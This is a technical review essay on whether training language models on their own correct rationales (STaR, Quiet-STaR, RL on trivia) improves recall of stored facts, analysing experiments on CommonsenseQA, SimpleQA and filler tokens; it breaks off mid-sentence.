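Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) had already tried adding explanations in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. They paid people to explain the correct answers to CommonsenseQA questions, trained a language model to write similar explanations, and gave its output to BERT along with each question. On the first release of the dataset, which had three options per question, BERT's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 72.6%.

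On the five-option version, which STaR later used, the generated explanations didn't help. BERT scored 55.7% with them and 56.7% without. When it was trained on the human explanations and tested without any, it scored 58.2%. For many of the questions BERT got wrong, the generated explanation contained the right answer. Rajani and colleagues also let the model see the answer before explaining it, which they called rationalization. Zelikman and colleagues credit them with inspiring STaR's rationalization step.

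Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, showed that a language model could write helpful reasoning without human explanations if the prompt gave it some structure. STaR went further by training the model on reasoning it had written.

### GPT-J's scores

Zelikman and colleagues tested the model on the 1,221 development questions, which it had not trained on. "Few-shot" here means that the prompt contains a few worked examples and the model's weights do not change.

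| Model and method | Correct | Training questions used |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, few-shot, answer only | 20.9% | almost none |
| GPT-J, few-shot, with rationales | 36.6% | almost none |
| LaMDA (137 billion parameters), few-shot, with rationales | 55.6% | almost none |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-J, STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-J, STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 86.7% |
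| GPT-3 (30 times larger), fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0% | 100% |

GPT-J probably knew something about everyday life before fine-tuning, even though its 20.9% in the top row is about what guessing would give. Fine-tuning the same weights on bare answers raised accuracy to 60.0% on questions it hadn't seen, and 9,741 short questions probably didn't teach it that much about the world. More likely, the model couldn't handle the five-option format before fine-tuning.

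About three quarters of the climb from 20.9% to 72.5% therefore needs no rationales. Rationales might explain STaR's lead over answer-only training, which is 8.8 points without rationalization and 12.5 with it. With 1,221 questions, luck can easily separate two equally good models by two or three points, and Zelikman and colleagues reported the best round, which slightly inflates STaR's result. Neither effect accounts for a lead of 8.8 points, but the half-point gap to GPT-3 is only six questions and could easily be chance.

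### The case for better use of held knowledge

These results are decent evidence that STaR taught GPT-J to use knowledge it already held. The model was given no reference text. The ten worked examples contain a few facts, such as that blotters absorb ink, but far too few to answer hundreds of new questions. Any facts GPT-J could have learned from the answer key were also available to the answer-only model, which trained on every question and still did worse. And GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, performed about as well as a model thirty times its size, which presumably stores far more knowledge. If GPT-J had been limited by how much it stored, rationales shouldn't have closed that gap.

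One question that GPT-J first got wrong and later got right was where John would have to go to eat at an Indian restaurant on top of the Space Needle. After training, the model wrote in its rationale that the Space Needle is a landmark in Seattle, then chose Seattle. It very probably already held that fact from pre-training.

The right-hand column of the table offers some further evidence that the model did not mainly memorize answers. The model attempts each training question once per round, so the share of questions that yield a usable rationale is also its accuracy on the training questions. Without rationalization, that accuracy was 69.7%, only slightly above the 68.8% on new questions, whereas memorization should have produced a much larger gap.

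With rationalization, the model correctly answered 78.2% of the training questions on its own, another 8.5% when shown the answer, and 72.5% of new questions. The gap of nearly six points between the first and last figures suggests that the model remembered some of the answers it had been shown, though the comparison is rough because the training-set figure comes from the previous round's model. Remembering those answers still wouldn't directly explain better scores on new questions.

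STaR's filter needs the answers to all the training questions, so the same column doesn't show that STaR did more with less data. The filter dropped the questions the model had failed, so STaR without rationalization trained on fewer and easier questions.

### The effect of ten worked examples

In the runs behind the headline figures, each training text began with the few-shot examples, and only then came the question and the model's own rationale. Zelikman and colleagues also trained without the examples:

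| | No examples in training text | Examples in training text |
|---|---|---|
| STaR without rationalization | 60.9% | 68.8% |
| STaR with rationalization | 69.9% | 72.5% |

The top-left figure is for the purest form of the method, in which the model trains only on its own correct rationales. This beats answer-only training by 0.9 points, or 11 questions. Taken alone, that is no evidence that self-written rationales taught GPT-J anything that bare answers didn't, which is a serious problem for the argument.

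It is less clear what the examples contributed. Zelikman and colleagues observed that including them when generating rationales greatly reduces "drift", in which later rationales look less and less like the original ten. Without the examples, the rationales may decay into text that no longer helps. In that case, good rationales do matter and the 60.9% only reflects bad ones. But the examples may also have helped in a way unrelated to self-generated reasoning, such as by reminding the model of the format each time. Training an answer-only model with ten examples before every question would have helped settle this. Zelikman and colleagues report only one answer-only baseline, 60.0%, so the 8.8-point lead may combine the effects of the rationales and the examples.

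The bottom row is more favorable to STaR. With rationalization and no examples, STaR still beat answer-only training by 9.9 points. The case that the model drew only on its own knowledge is weakest here, because it wrote some of its rationales while seeing the right answer. But the answer-only model also trained on the right answers to all of the questions, so the answers can't fully explain the gain. Rationalization may have helped by adding the harder questions that the filter would otherwise have removed.

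### What the kept rationales contain

If training improves retrieval, the rationales should state useful facts. Many do, like the one about the Space Needle. Others reach the right answer without stating anything useful, and Zelikman and colleagues published a collection of these. When asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that it would increase knowledge, and chose "increased knowledge". In another example, a squirrel ran up to its home, and the model had to choose what the small dog was likely to be barking up. It wrote that squirrels are not small dogs, then correctly chose a tree.

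Rationales that the model writes after seeing the answer are often no better. For a question about which state has Blue Ridge mountains called Blue Mountain, GPT-J wrote that the answer must be a state with mountains, and then gave Pennsylvania. The same reasoning fits Virginia and Montana, which were also options. Zelikman and colleagues say that such output "resembles template-matching more than reasoning". These samples come from GPT-J before any fine-tuning, so they show the training data for the first round, not the final model's output.

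Luck must account for a good number of the kept rationales. Suppose the model properly solves a share $s$ of the questions and guesses evenly among the five options on the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$s+\frac{1-s}{5}.$$

For the few-shot accuracy of 36.6%, $s$ is about 21%, and the other 16 points are lucky guesses. By this estimate, if GPT-J did as well on the training questions, 43% of the rationales kept in the first round supported a guessed answer. At 69.7% accuracy, the share falls to about 11%. The estimate is crude, since GPT-J could often have ruled out an option or two, but it explains why the filter keeps so much poor reasoning.

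A worthless rationale doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacked the fact. The model may have selected the answer before writing anything, then generated text to go with it. Zelikman and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that rationales must help because STaR beats answer-only training. The 60.9% figure makes that argument weaker than it looks.

### Did people find the rationales better?

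Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales by how well they justified the correct answer. They used 50 questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before training and after STaR without rationalization. Each worker saw ten of these questions, each with a rationale GPT-J generated before training, one it generated after, and one written by a human. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the one from before training (p = 0.039), a split of about 57 to 43.

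They were also 74% more likely to prefer the STaR rationale to the human one. This result is less impressive than it sounds because some of the human rationales, which came from the dataset that Rajani and colleagues had collected, were poor. For a question about where fungus grows, the human explanation was "Rivers flow trough valleys", a sentence that appears more than 400 times in one version of the dataset. Zelikman and colleagues say they don't claim human-level rationales.

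The published rationales, unlike the rankings, show that the model skips straight to the answer less often after training. Before training, about a dozen of the 50 rationales go directly from restating the question to giving the answer. For the fungus question, the untrained model wrote only that the answer must be a place where fungus grows, and that it is a cave. After training, just one of the 50 omits the step in between. The trained model nearly always puts a general statement there, such as that fungus grows in caves or that train stations are places where trains stop. Filtering seems to have strengthened this habit, which might help with retrieval. But the statement isn't always relevant. To explain why debauched celebrations lead to drunkenness, the model wrote that alcohol is a depressant.

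The ratings can't show whether this habit led to more correct answers, because GPT-J had already answered all 50 questions correctly without training. Testing that would require questions it answered correctly only after training.

### Same dataset, same writers

A model can also do better on new CommonsenseQA questions by getting used to the dataset. Ten people wrote more than 85% of the questions, and the standard split puts their work in both the training and test sets. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained a small version of BERT to identify who wrote a question. For the five most productive writers, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

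They then removed one productive writer's questions at a time from the training set and tested BERT on them. Moving a small share of these questions back into training raised accuracy on the rest by 10 to 20 points, although the total amount of training data stayed the same. A few dozen or a few hundred questions about unrelated things can't have taught BERT the facts behind the others, so it must have learned how that person writes questions or invents wrong answers.

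However, accuracy fell in only about half of the cases when Geva and colleagues tested on writers who were absent from training and had written only a few questions each. Talmor and colleagues found that another kind of overlap lowered scores. Trained models did about five points worse when test questions shared a central concept with training questions, presumably because a model that has learned to link *river* with *bridge* goes wrong when the answer is *waterfall*.

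The question writers' habits are a good reason to distrust the rise from 36.6% to 72.5%, since the few-shot model was given only ten examples while the STaR model was trained on thousands of questions by the same people. These habits are a weaker objection to STaR's lead over answer-only training, because the answer-only model had the same chance to learn them, though STaR might still benefit more from them. Zelikman and colleagues warn that the method amplifies whatever leads to correct answers on a given dataset, including biases, and that rationalization makes this worse.

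Zelikman and colleagues report commonsense results only on CommonsenseQA, so they don't show how much of the skill carries over to other datasets. Rajani and colleagues trained a model to write explanations on CommonsenseQA, then had it write them for two other commonsense tests. With these explanations, accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2% to 83.6% on one test and from 89.8% to 89.5% on the other. This is only weak evidence about STaR, because their explainer had learned from people and a separate model gave the answers.

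### Learning to think from ordinary web pages

Training without any CommonsenseQA questions more thoroughly excludes the influence of the answer key and the writers' habits. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) did this in *Quiet-STaR* with Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on web text and used the text that came next in place of an answer key.

At every token, the model writes several short "thoughts" and then predicts the text that follows. A small added network decides how far each thought should influence the prediction. The reward for a thought $T_j$ depends on how probable the real continuation $X$ becomes after it, compared with the average over the thoughts sampled at the same place:

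$$r_j=\log p(X\mid T_j)-\overline{\log p(X)}.$$

Training then makes thoughts with a positive reward more likely. For instance, in one thought about a page on magnesium nitride, the model began to write out the reaction of magnesium with nitrogen, which helped it predict that the compound is made by heating magnesium.

After Mistral was trained this way on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages, its CommonsenseQA score rose from 36.3% to 47.2%. Training on C4, a broader sample of the web, gave a score of 42.6%. Training included no task questions and the test prompt included no worked examples, so leaked answers, familiarity with the dataset's writers, and practice at five-option questions can't explain the rise.

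Unlike STaR, this method uses outside text, so the model could have learned new facts from it. This is unlikely for two reasons. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (Huang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) puts the training text at only 0.2 million tokens, about the length of a long novel. Training on C4 also helped less than training on pages of mathematics, which contain little about everyday matters such as where people keep paper towels. If new facts were responsible for the improvement, C4 should have helped more.

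The scoring method is a bigger worry. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues scored the model on the probabilities it gave to the letters A to E, not on a written answer. As Huang and colleagues write out the formula, the score for a question is the probability of the right letter divided by the total for all five. Suppose a model gives the right letter 40% and each of the others 15%. If training raises the 40% to 60%, the score goes up by 20 points, but the model still prefers the same, correct answer. Some of the rise from 36.3% to 47.2% could therefore be greater confidence in answers that Mistral already favoured. Because of this scoring method, the 47.2% also isn't comparable with STaR's 72.5%.

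There are some signs that the thoughts help with recall. On average they barely improved the prediction of web text, but they helped more with difficult tokens. Based on one example, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues suggest that thoughts help most when the model needs to recall something relevant, such as the name of an applicable theorem. Longer thoughts also worked better. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment, Mistral's score rose from 35.4% to 39.3% with thoughts of 8 tokens, 43.4% with 12 and 45.3% with 16, though the 16-token model was also trained to predict further ahead. A newer model, Qwen2.5 7B, rose from 52.4% to 66.5% with 16-token thoughts.

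Huang and colleagues then shortened the thoughts in stages, and finally trained the model to predict as well without a thought as with one. The resulting Mistral model writes nothing before it answers, and it scored 49.2%, compared with 45.3% for the model that generates a thought at every token. Qwen lost some of its gain but still scored 60.3%, well above where it started. These models had trained for longer, and greater confidence could also have raised their scores. But if the thoughts had helped only by putting useful words before the answer, removing them should have erased most of the gain.

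## Why does writing a rationale help a model recall a single fact?

Many models answer questions about a single fact better if they write something first, even with no further training. This is unexpected because nobody can deduce, for example, who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A model should either be able to give the name at once or gain nothing from thinking. The reasons writing helps matter here because filtering and fine-tuning can only strengthen what a model's rationales already do some of the time.

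A model that answers without writing a rationale has to produce the first token of its answer straight from the question. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) attributes many closed-book errors to a wrong first token. When the model is given the correct first token, it completes the answer and often recognizes it as correct. The cue reveals part of the answer, so some of these successes may be assisted guesses. Still, the model seems to have trouble getting from the question to the start of the answer, and anything it writes beforehand could make that step easier.

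### Switching the rationale off and on

Some models can answer with or without a rationale, depending on a setting. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) used three of these: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so a difference in accuracy can't come from a difference in stored facts.

Gekhman and colleagues used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up set of hard trivia questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions are built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?". The second set covers the same four kinds of fact as *Inside-Out* (spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors). With 100 samples per question, rationales raised pass@k for every model on both sets. The gain often grew with k, and for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified some pass@k values nearly doubled. Gekhman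 and colleagues conclude that rationales bring out answers that are "effectively unreachable" without them, rather than only raising the probability of answers that were already likely.

The results at large k need some caution because a model that considers different candidates each time will spread its guesses more widely, which raises pass@100 even without any added knowledge. The Qwen comparison also used different sampler settings in the two modes. Qwen could sample only from the most probable tokens that together made up 80% of the probability without a rationale, or 95% with one. An answer whose first token fell outside the 80% could therefore never appear without a rationale, however many samples were drawn. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the same settings in both modes, and its accuracy on a single try also rose, which wider guessing wouldn't explain.

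To compare models, Gekhman and colleagues averaged the relative improvement over all values of k, giving larger k more weight. If $a_k$ is pass@k with rationales and $b_k$ is pass@k without them, the measure is

$$\Omega(N)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} k\left(a_k/b_k-1\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}k}.$$

With N = 100, about half the weight falls on values of k above 70. Weaker models gained the most by this measure. The researchers take this as a sign that weaker models have more knowledge they can't easily reach, but part of the pattern comes from the formula. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as a 100% improvement and a rise from 50% to 60% as 20%, so models that start low have an advantage.

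Rationales probably don't help mainly by breaking hard questions into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step, and Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that multi-step questions gained more from rationales, though there were too few of them to rule out a modest difference.

### Better recall, or more attempts?

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, ran a similar comparison on 800 SimpleQA questions. They also recorded how often each model declined to answer, which makes it possible to work out how many of its attempts were right:

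| Model | Correct, no thinking | Correct, thinking | Attempts that were right, no thinking | Attempts that were right, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 45% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 15% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 30% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 38% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 8% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 5% | 10% |

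GPT-5 clearly improved, since it attempted more questions and got a larger share of its attempts right. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly doubled its score, mostly by attempting 70% of the questions, up from 42%. Most of the models, including Gemini, were prompted to answer only when sure, so thinking may have led Gemini to give answers it would otherwise have withheld. That could still involve some recall, because the extra answers were right about as often as the original ones. But giving an answer it would have withheld is a different benefit from recalling a name it couldn't recall before.

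The two small Qwen models did not improve in overall accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models may store too little information about these obscure facts for thinking to help with recall.

### Extra tokens as room to compute

A language model passes every token through the same fixed stack of layers. Text between the question and the answer adds positions at which those layers run, and the model can use their results when it answers. This could help regardless of what the text says, which Gekhman and colleagues call the *computational buffer* effect.

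In an experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash, researchers replaced each rationale with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original's length, and then had the model answer.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single try | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Its own rationale | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row leaves out a few questions (25 from the first set and 39 from the second), so it isn't strictly comparable. Even if Gemini would have answered all of those correctly, the filler, which has no content, still accounts for at least 60% of the single-try gain on SimpleQA-Verified and 75% on EntityQuestions. Real rationales have a clearer advantage over many tries, where Gekhman and colleagues found that no amount of filler matched them.

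The filler might have helped because Gemini works better in its thinking mode, for instance if its training included more examples of that mode. A control used a single "Let me think." in thinking mode, and the repeated version consistently did better. Both versions use the same mode and neither adds information, so that difference must come from length. The rise from 20.6% to 26.2% may come partly from length and partly from the mode.

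In one case, Gemini was asked when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. It answered 2019 without a rationale and correctly answered 2018 with one. The rationale only restated the question and planned a web search that the model couldn't run. Repeated filler also produced 2018, while a single sentence of filler led to a wrong answer. A one-year difference on one question could be luck, but the example shows that a successful rationale may contain little information.

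Adding filler improved performance on SimpleQA-Verified until the input reached about 2,000 tokens, but performance declined at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. The decline may be related to how little thousands of repetitions resemble normal text.

### What happens in the filler

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the internals of DeepSeek V3 while it processed filler such as dots, numbers or letters. The model, which hadn't been trained with RL to write rationales, answered questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?". A few hundred dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer raised accuracy from 54% to about 72%. Scrambled sequences raised it by about 10 points less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect, because a model processes text from left to right and can't work on a question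 it hasn't reached.

They then translated the hidden states at the filler dots into the tokens those states most favoured. In a version with two facts to add, the first fact appeared early in the dots, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. To test whether the model was using this content, they took 500 pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts, and copied the stored states for the dots from one question into the other. The answer to the question the states came from rose from about 96th place to 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of pairs.

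So a model can retrieve a fact while reading dots, and that fact then influences its answer. It is less clear how much the dots help with retrieval itself, because these questions also require addition. In the two-fact version, both facts were visible in the hidden states even when the answer was wrong, and only the sum was missing. Some of the rise to 72% is therefore probably due to better arithmetic. *Thinking to Recall* is better evidence on recall because its questions involve almost no calculation.

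Gekhman and colleagues describe extra tokens as a way around the limited depth of a single pass through the model. That description fits a written rationale, because each word the model chooses goes back in at the bottom layer, which allows more steps in sequence. It doesn't quite fit fixed filler, such as a string of dots. The state at any layer depends only on lower layers, at the same position or earlier ones, so a model with 60 layers can still do at most 60 steps in sequence. Adding dots only lets it do more work in parallel. Consistent with this, Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate results appeared in the same order of layers with dots as without them, but spread over more positions. The extra sequential steps are one reason to expect that real rationales can do things that filler can't.

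If most of the benefit came from the buffer, training on rationales could help by getting a model to write more before answering, or to make better use of the extra positions. The content of the rationales would hardly matter. Even useless rationales that STaR's filter kept, such as GPT-J's statement that squirrels are not small dogs, might then help, though probably not in GPT-J's case. Brauer and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which filler dots didn't help the commercial models of the time, and the effect still varies. Qwen 3 480B got a little better at letter puzzles with filler but no better at addition.

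### Facts that cue other facts

The rationales in *Thinking to Recall* list candidate answers, mention related facts or describe a search. They rarely contain deductions. Gekhman and colleagues propose that the related facts make the answer easier to retrieve, much as hearing "doctor" makes a person quicker to think of "nurse". They call this *factual priming*.

To test it, they had to separate the facts from everything else in the rationale, including the answer:

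1. A language model extracted every complete factual statement from the rationale, leaving out plans and comments on the question.
2. A second pass deleted statements that only repeated the question.
3. A third pass deleted statements that presented the correct answer as the answer, and then did the same for the answer Gemini had actually given, if that was different.
4. Gemini answered the question again with the remaining facts in its prompt and thinking switched off.

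For comparison, Gemini also answered after a meaningless sentence repeated to the length of the list of facts. It did considerably better with the facts than with this filler, and the facts recovered most of the pass@k gain from full rationales. Gemini did better still when the list replaced the rationale in thinking mode. On EntityQuestions, the list then matched the full rationales, although it was far shorter.

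When asked for the 10th king of Nepal without a rationale, Gemini wrongly named Jitari Malla. Its rationale listed all ten kings and ended with Birendra, the right answer. The filter deleted Birendra from the list, but Gemini still answered correctly when given the other nine kings with thinking off. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. The list makes the question easier because the model only has to recall who came after the ninth king. Its weights may well store the order of succession without storing each king's number. Similarly, a model can fail to name the band that first played at the Boardwalk but still be able to say where Oasis first played.

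The extracted facts could still have given the answer away. The third step kept statements that mentioned the answer in another context, so the right name might have been one of the few in the list. Gekhman and colleagues therefore repeated the test after deleting every statement that contained the answer. The facts then helped less, but still clearly more than the filler.

If Gemini found the answer early in its rationale, many of the facts it wrote afterwards would be details about that answer. Deleting the name leaves those details, which point to the answer more precisely than anything the model would have written while still searching. The experiment therefore shows that a model can get from these facts to the answer, but not that Gemini originally reached it that way. Cutting each rationale off just before the answer first appears would come closer to testing this.

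If priming works as described, training could teach a model which facts to bring up. A model that usually starts by restating the question might learn to name the country, the decade or the other members of the band instead.

In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to write short linking facts, which a second, frozen copy used to answer questions. The writer was rewarded when the answer was right. On closed-book questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy rose from 24.2% with an untrained writer to 30.0% with the trained one. Because the answering copy never changed, the improvement must have come from the facts it received. But nothing stopped the writer from including the answer in those facts, so it may have learned to answer the questions as much as to give cues. These questions also require combining several facts. On three sets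 of single-fact questions, where the prompt also supplied a few related facts, the trained writer's additions raised accuracy by only 0.8 to 2.4 points over answering directly.

### Working down a hierarchy

Some facts have a place in a formal system, so a model can reach them naturally by narrowing down through the system's categories. In the ICD-9 medical coding system, 57.95 means replacing a urinary catheter that stays in place. Codes 55 to 59 cover operations on the urinary system, 57 covers those on the bladder, and 57.9 covers other bladder operations.

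In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) asked two related models what the code means. DeepSeek-V3, which normally answers without a rationale, chose an operation to lower pressure in the eye. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a rationale first, worked from the chapter to the category to the code in its rationale and chose the catheter. The researchers then told V3 to recall the general category and structure of the code before answering. With this *structured prompting*, V3 also chose the catheter.

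They repeated the comparison on MedConceptsQA, a set of four-option questions about medical codes. Each model answered three times, and the most common answer counted:

| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.1% | 77.8% | 23.7 |
| Answer with an explanation | 63.2% | 79.0% | 15.8 |
| Structured | 71.7% | 79.2% | 7.5 |

The gap narrowed almost entirely because V3 improved. The prompt contains no medical facts but closed two thirds of the gap, so V3 must have already held much of the information it had failed to use. R1 hardly changed, presumably because it already works through the codes by itself.

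It is harder to tell whether the hierarchy caused the improvement. The explanation prompt called for the answer first, so V3's explanation came too late to affect it. Only the structured prompt had V3 write before answering, and it also had V3 assess the four options one at a time. The extra 8.5 points over the explanation prompt might therefore come from the hierarchy, from eliminating options, or just from writing anything before the answer. The 9.1 points that V3 gained from the explanation prompt are odd if V3 kept to the format, because nothing it wrote before the answer had changed. Differences in the wording of the instructions may explain that gain.

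Multiple choice also makes partial knowledge look like recall. The other options for 57.95 concerned the eye, a joint and the heart, so a model that knows only that 57 relates to the bladder can answer correctly without knowing what 57.95 means.

PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known people, places and works, has neither the options nor the codes. The steps in its structured prompt were to identify the type of fact, recall relevant facts and then answer. With this prompt, V3's score rose from 43.0% to 56.9%, the same as R1's with that prompt. Kimi K2.5 gave the wrong capital for Poni Province when it answered directly. With the structured prompt, it first wrote that the province is in Burkina Faso and then correctly named Gaoua. This looks just like factual priming. Working down a hierarchy is probably a special case of it, in which the system determines which facts to recall and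 in what order.

A fixed order should matter more when the route is long. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking models for the nearest category that two patent codes share and scoring how well they recalled the steps leading to it. On the shortest routes, which had two steps, V3 scored 0.865 and R1 scored 0.725. R1 scored higher from four steps onward, and its lead at six steps was 0.107. The size of these differences is uncertain because there were only 20 questions at each length, but a similar reversal appeared on a larger set built from categories such as "SportsLeague". R1's lower score on short routes suggests that thinking can hurt recall when a model can already recall the answer directly.

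Training could teach a model a procedure here, such as starting with the chapter when asked about a code. The procedure should carry over to codes outside the training set, and help less with facts that belong to no system. The results with V3 also show that a good prompt can supply much of the procedure without any training. Zhang and colleagues then tested training directly, on facts the model hadn't trained on.

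### When the recalled facts are false

A model that writes its own cues can write false ones. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in 100 rationales per question by having Gemini look up each one on the web. They compared rationales in which every fact was true with those that contained at least one false fact:

| Share ending in a correct answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
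| All facts true | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false fact | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Question difficulty alone could explain this gap, because a model that knows little about a subject will get both the details and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared rationales for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten rationales of each kind, plotted the accuracy of the false-fact group against that of the all-true group, and fitted a line. Its slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. They take a slope below 1 to mean that false facts are associated with wrong answers even when difficulty is held constant.

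A slope below 1 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random error in the measured accuracies also flattens the line. Suppose false facts made no difference, and that the questions' true accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With n all-true rationales per question, the expected slope would be

$$\frac{n}{n+2},$$

which is 0.83 for ten rationales and 0.96 for fifty. The reported slopes could therefore be partly or even wholly due to noise, depending on how many rationales the typical question had. The average difference in accuracy within each question would be a more reliable measure.

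Even a real difference within questions wouldn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer. The model may settle on an answer and then invent details to support it. Zhao and colleagues describe a case where gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, first wrote that a researcher had "maybe" received an honour in 2005. It then mentioned sources it couldn't have consulted, and finally wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the year, which was wrong. They also report that wrong answers first appear 46% of the way through short rationales but only 17% of the way through long ones, which they see as a sign of early commitment. But the long rationales were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer came after roughly three times as much text as in the short ones.

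Whatever the cause, rationales that state true facts are more likely to lead to correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues calculated Gemini's expected accuracy if it answered only from selected rationales. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 30.2% with rationales that stated at least one fact, and to 31.3% if all the facts also had to be true. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%. This method has limited use for answering questions, since anyone who can check every fact on the web could look up the answer instead.

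Checking the facts in rationales makes more sense as a way of choosing training data. STaR's filter checks only the final answer, so it removes some rationales with false facts but keeps many others. If half of a model's rationales contained a false fact and the SimpleQA-Verified rates in the table held, 39% of the rationales that passed the filter would still contain one. Fine-tuning on them would make the false statements more likely, along with the correct answers. A filter that also checked the facts would avoid this, but it would bring in outside information.

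### Why longer thinking soon stops helping

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models at different lengths of thinking and found that longer thinking didn't help most of them. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as much at its highest setting, with almost no change in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained more than six points on SimpleQA when its limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, partly because the lower limit cut its rationales short, but it gained nothing more at 2,048. Longer thinking did make several models decline fewer questions. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined when it thought less.

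They also give a mathematical reason for the limit. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, and suppose that it is equally likely to be any of m candidates and can't be inferred from anything else. Let $\hat p$ be the trained model and $\hat R$ its final answer. Everything the model writes comes from its weights and some randomness, so the final answer can't contain more information about A than the weights do:

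$$I(A;\hat R\mid c)\;\le\; I(A;\hat p\mid c).$$

A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy:

$$\Pr[\hat R = A\mid c]\;\le\;\frac{I(A;\hat p\mid c)+\log 2}{\log m}.$$

With 1,024 candidates and no information about the answer in the weights, a model's accuracy can't exceed 10%. This bound is loose, since guessing would be right only 0.1% of the time. With 4 bits of information, the limit is 50%. Thinking can help a model reach the limit but can't raise it. This limit doesn't apply to facts that a model can infer from others, which may be why thinking recovered some of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had classed as not encoded.

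Models may still fall short of the limit because they don't think in the most useful way. Ma and Hewitt added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of models that already write rationales by default. For gpt-oss-20b, this raised recall by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 points on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. It didn't help with mathematics, which developers usually use to train these models to reason. The gains are small, but they suggest that a model's default rationales are not its best ones for recalling facts, so training could improve them.

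## Does training on its own correct rationales help a model recall facts it was not trained on?

Training on its own correct rationales helps a model recall untrained facts a little when the trainer samples the rationales once, and clearly more when the model keeps writing new ones as it learns. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. Ma and Hewitt trained a model on trivia questions with rationales and tested it on questions from other datasets. Zhang and colleagues ran a much smaller test, but controlled which facts the model saw and compared four kinds of training on the same questions.

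### Training on trivia

Ma and Hewitt started from gpt-oss-20b, which already writes a short rationale before it answers, and trained two versions of it on TriviaQA. For the first, they sampled outputs from the original model, kept 40,000 that contained the right answer, and fine-tuned on the rationales and answers together. They call this Reasoning-SFT, but it is the same method as static RFT. They trained the second version with RL. At each of 1,240 steps, the model answered 32 questions eight times each. An exact match earned a reward of 1, a longer answer that contained the right one earned 0.5, and a reply in the wrong format lost 0.1.

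These are the lenient scores, which don't penalize a correct answer for its phrasing:

| Test questions | Untrained | Static RFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy went from 71.5% to 72.5% with static RFT and 74.5% with RL.

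The TriviaQA row is the least useful for this question. Ma and Hewitt don't describe checking whether the training and test questions share facts, so RL could have taught the model some test answers directly. Static RFT was less likely to do this because its filter kept only answers the model could already produce. Natural Questions is a better test because its questions come from a different source, though a few facts probably overlap there too. RL's 4.2-point gain on Natural Questions is statistically significant. Ma and Hewitt report no significance test for static RFT's 0.8-point gain.

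Before training, gpt-oss-20b failed 69.3% of Natural Questions. Static RFT recovered about 1% of those failures and RL about 6%, after subtracting questions the model newly got wrong. On SimpleQA, both methods recovered well under 1% of failures, and RL's gain isn't significant. This is expected if training improves retrieval, since a model of this size probably lacks most of SimpleQA's obscure facts. The 2.1-point gain on HotpotQA may come from combining facts better.

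### Why one batch of rationales teaches so little

Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $t$. The filter keeps only the correct samples, and the average fine-tuning step on those is

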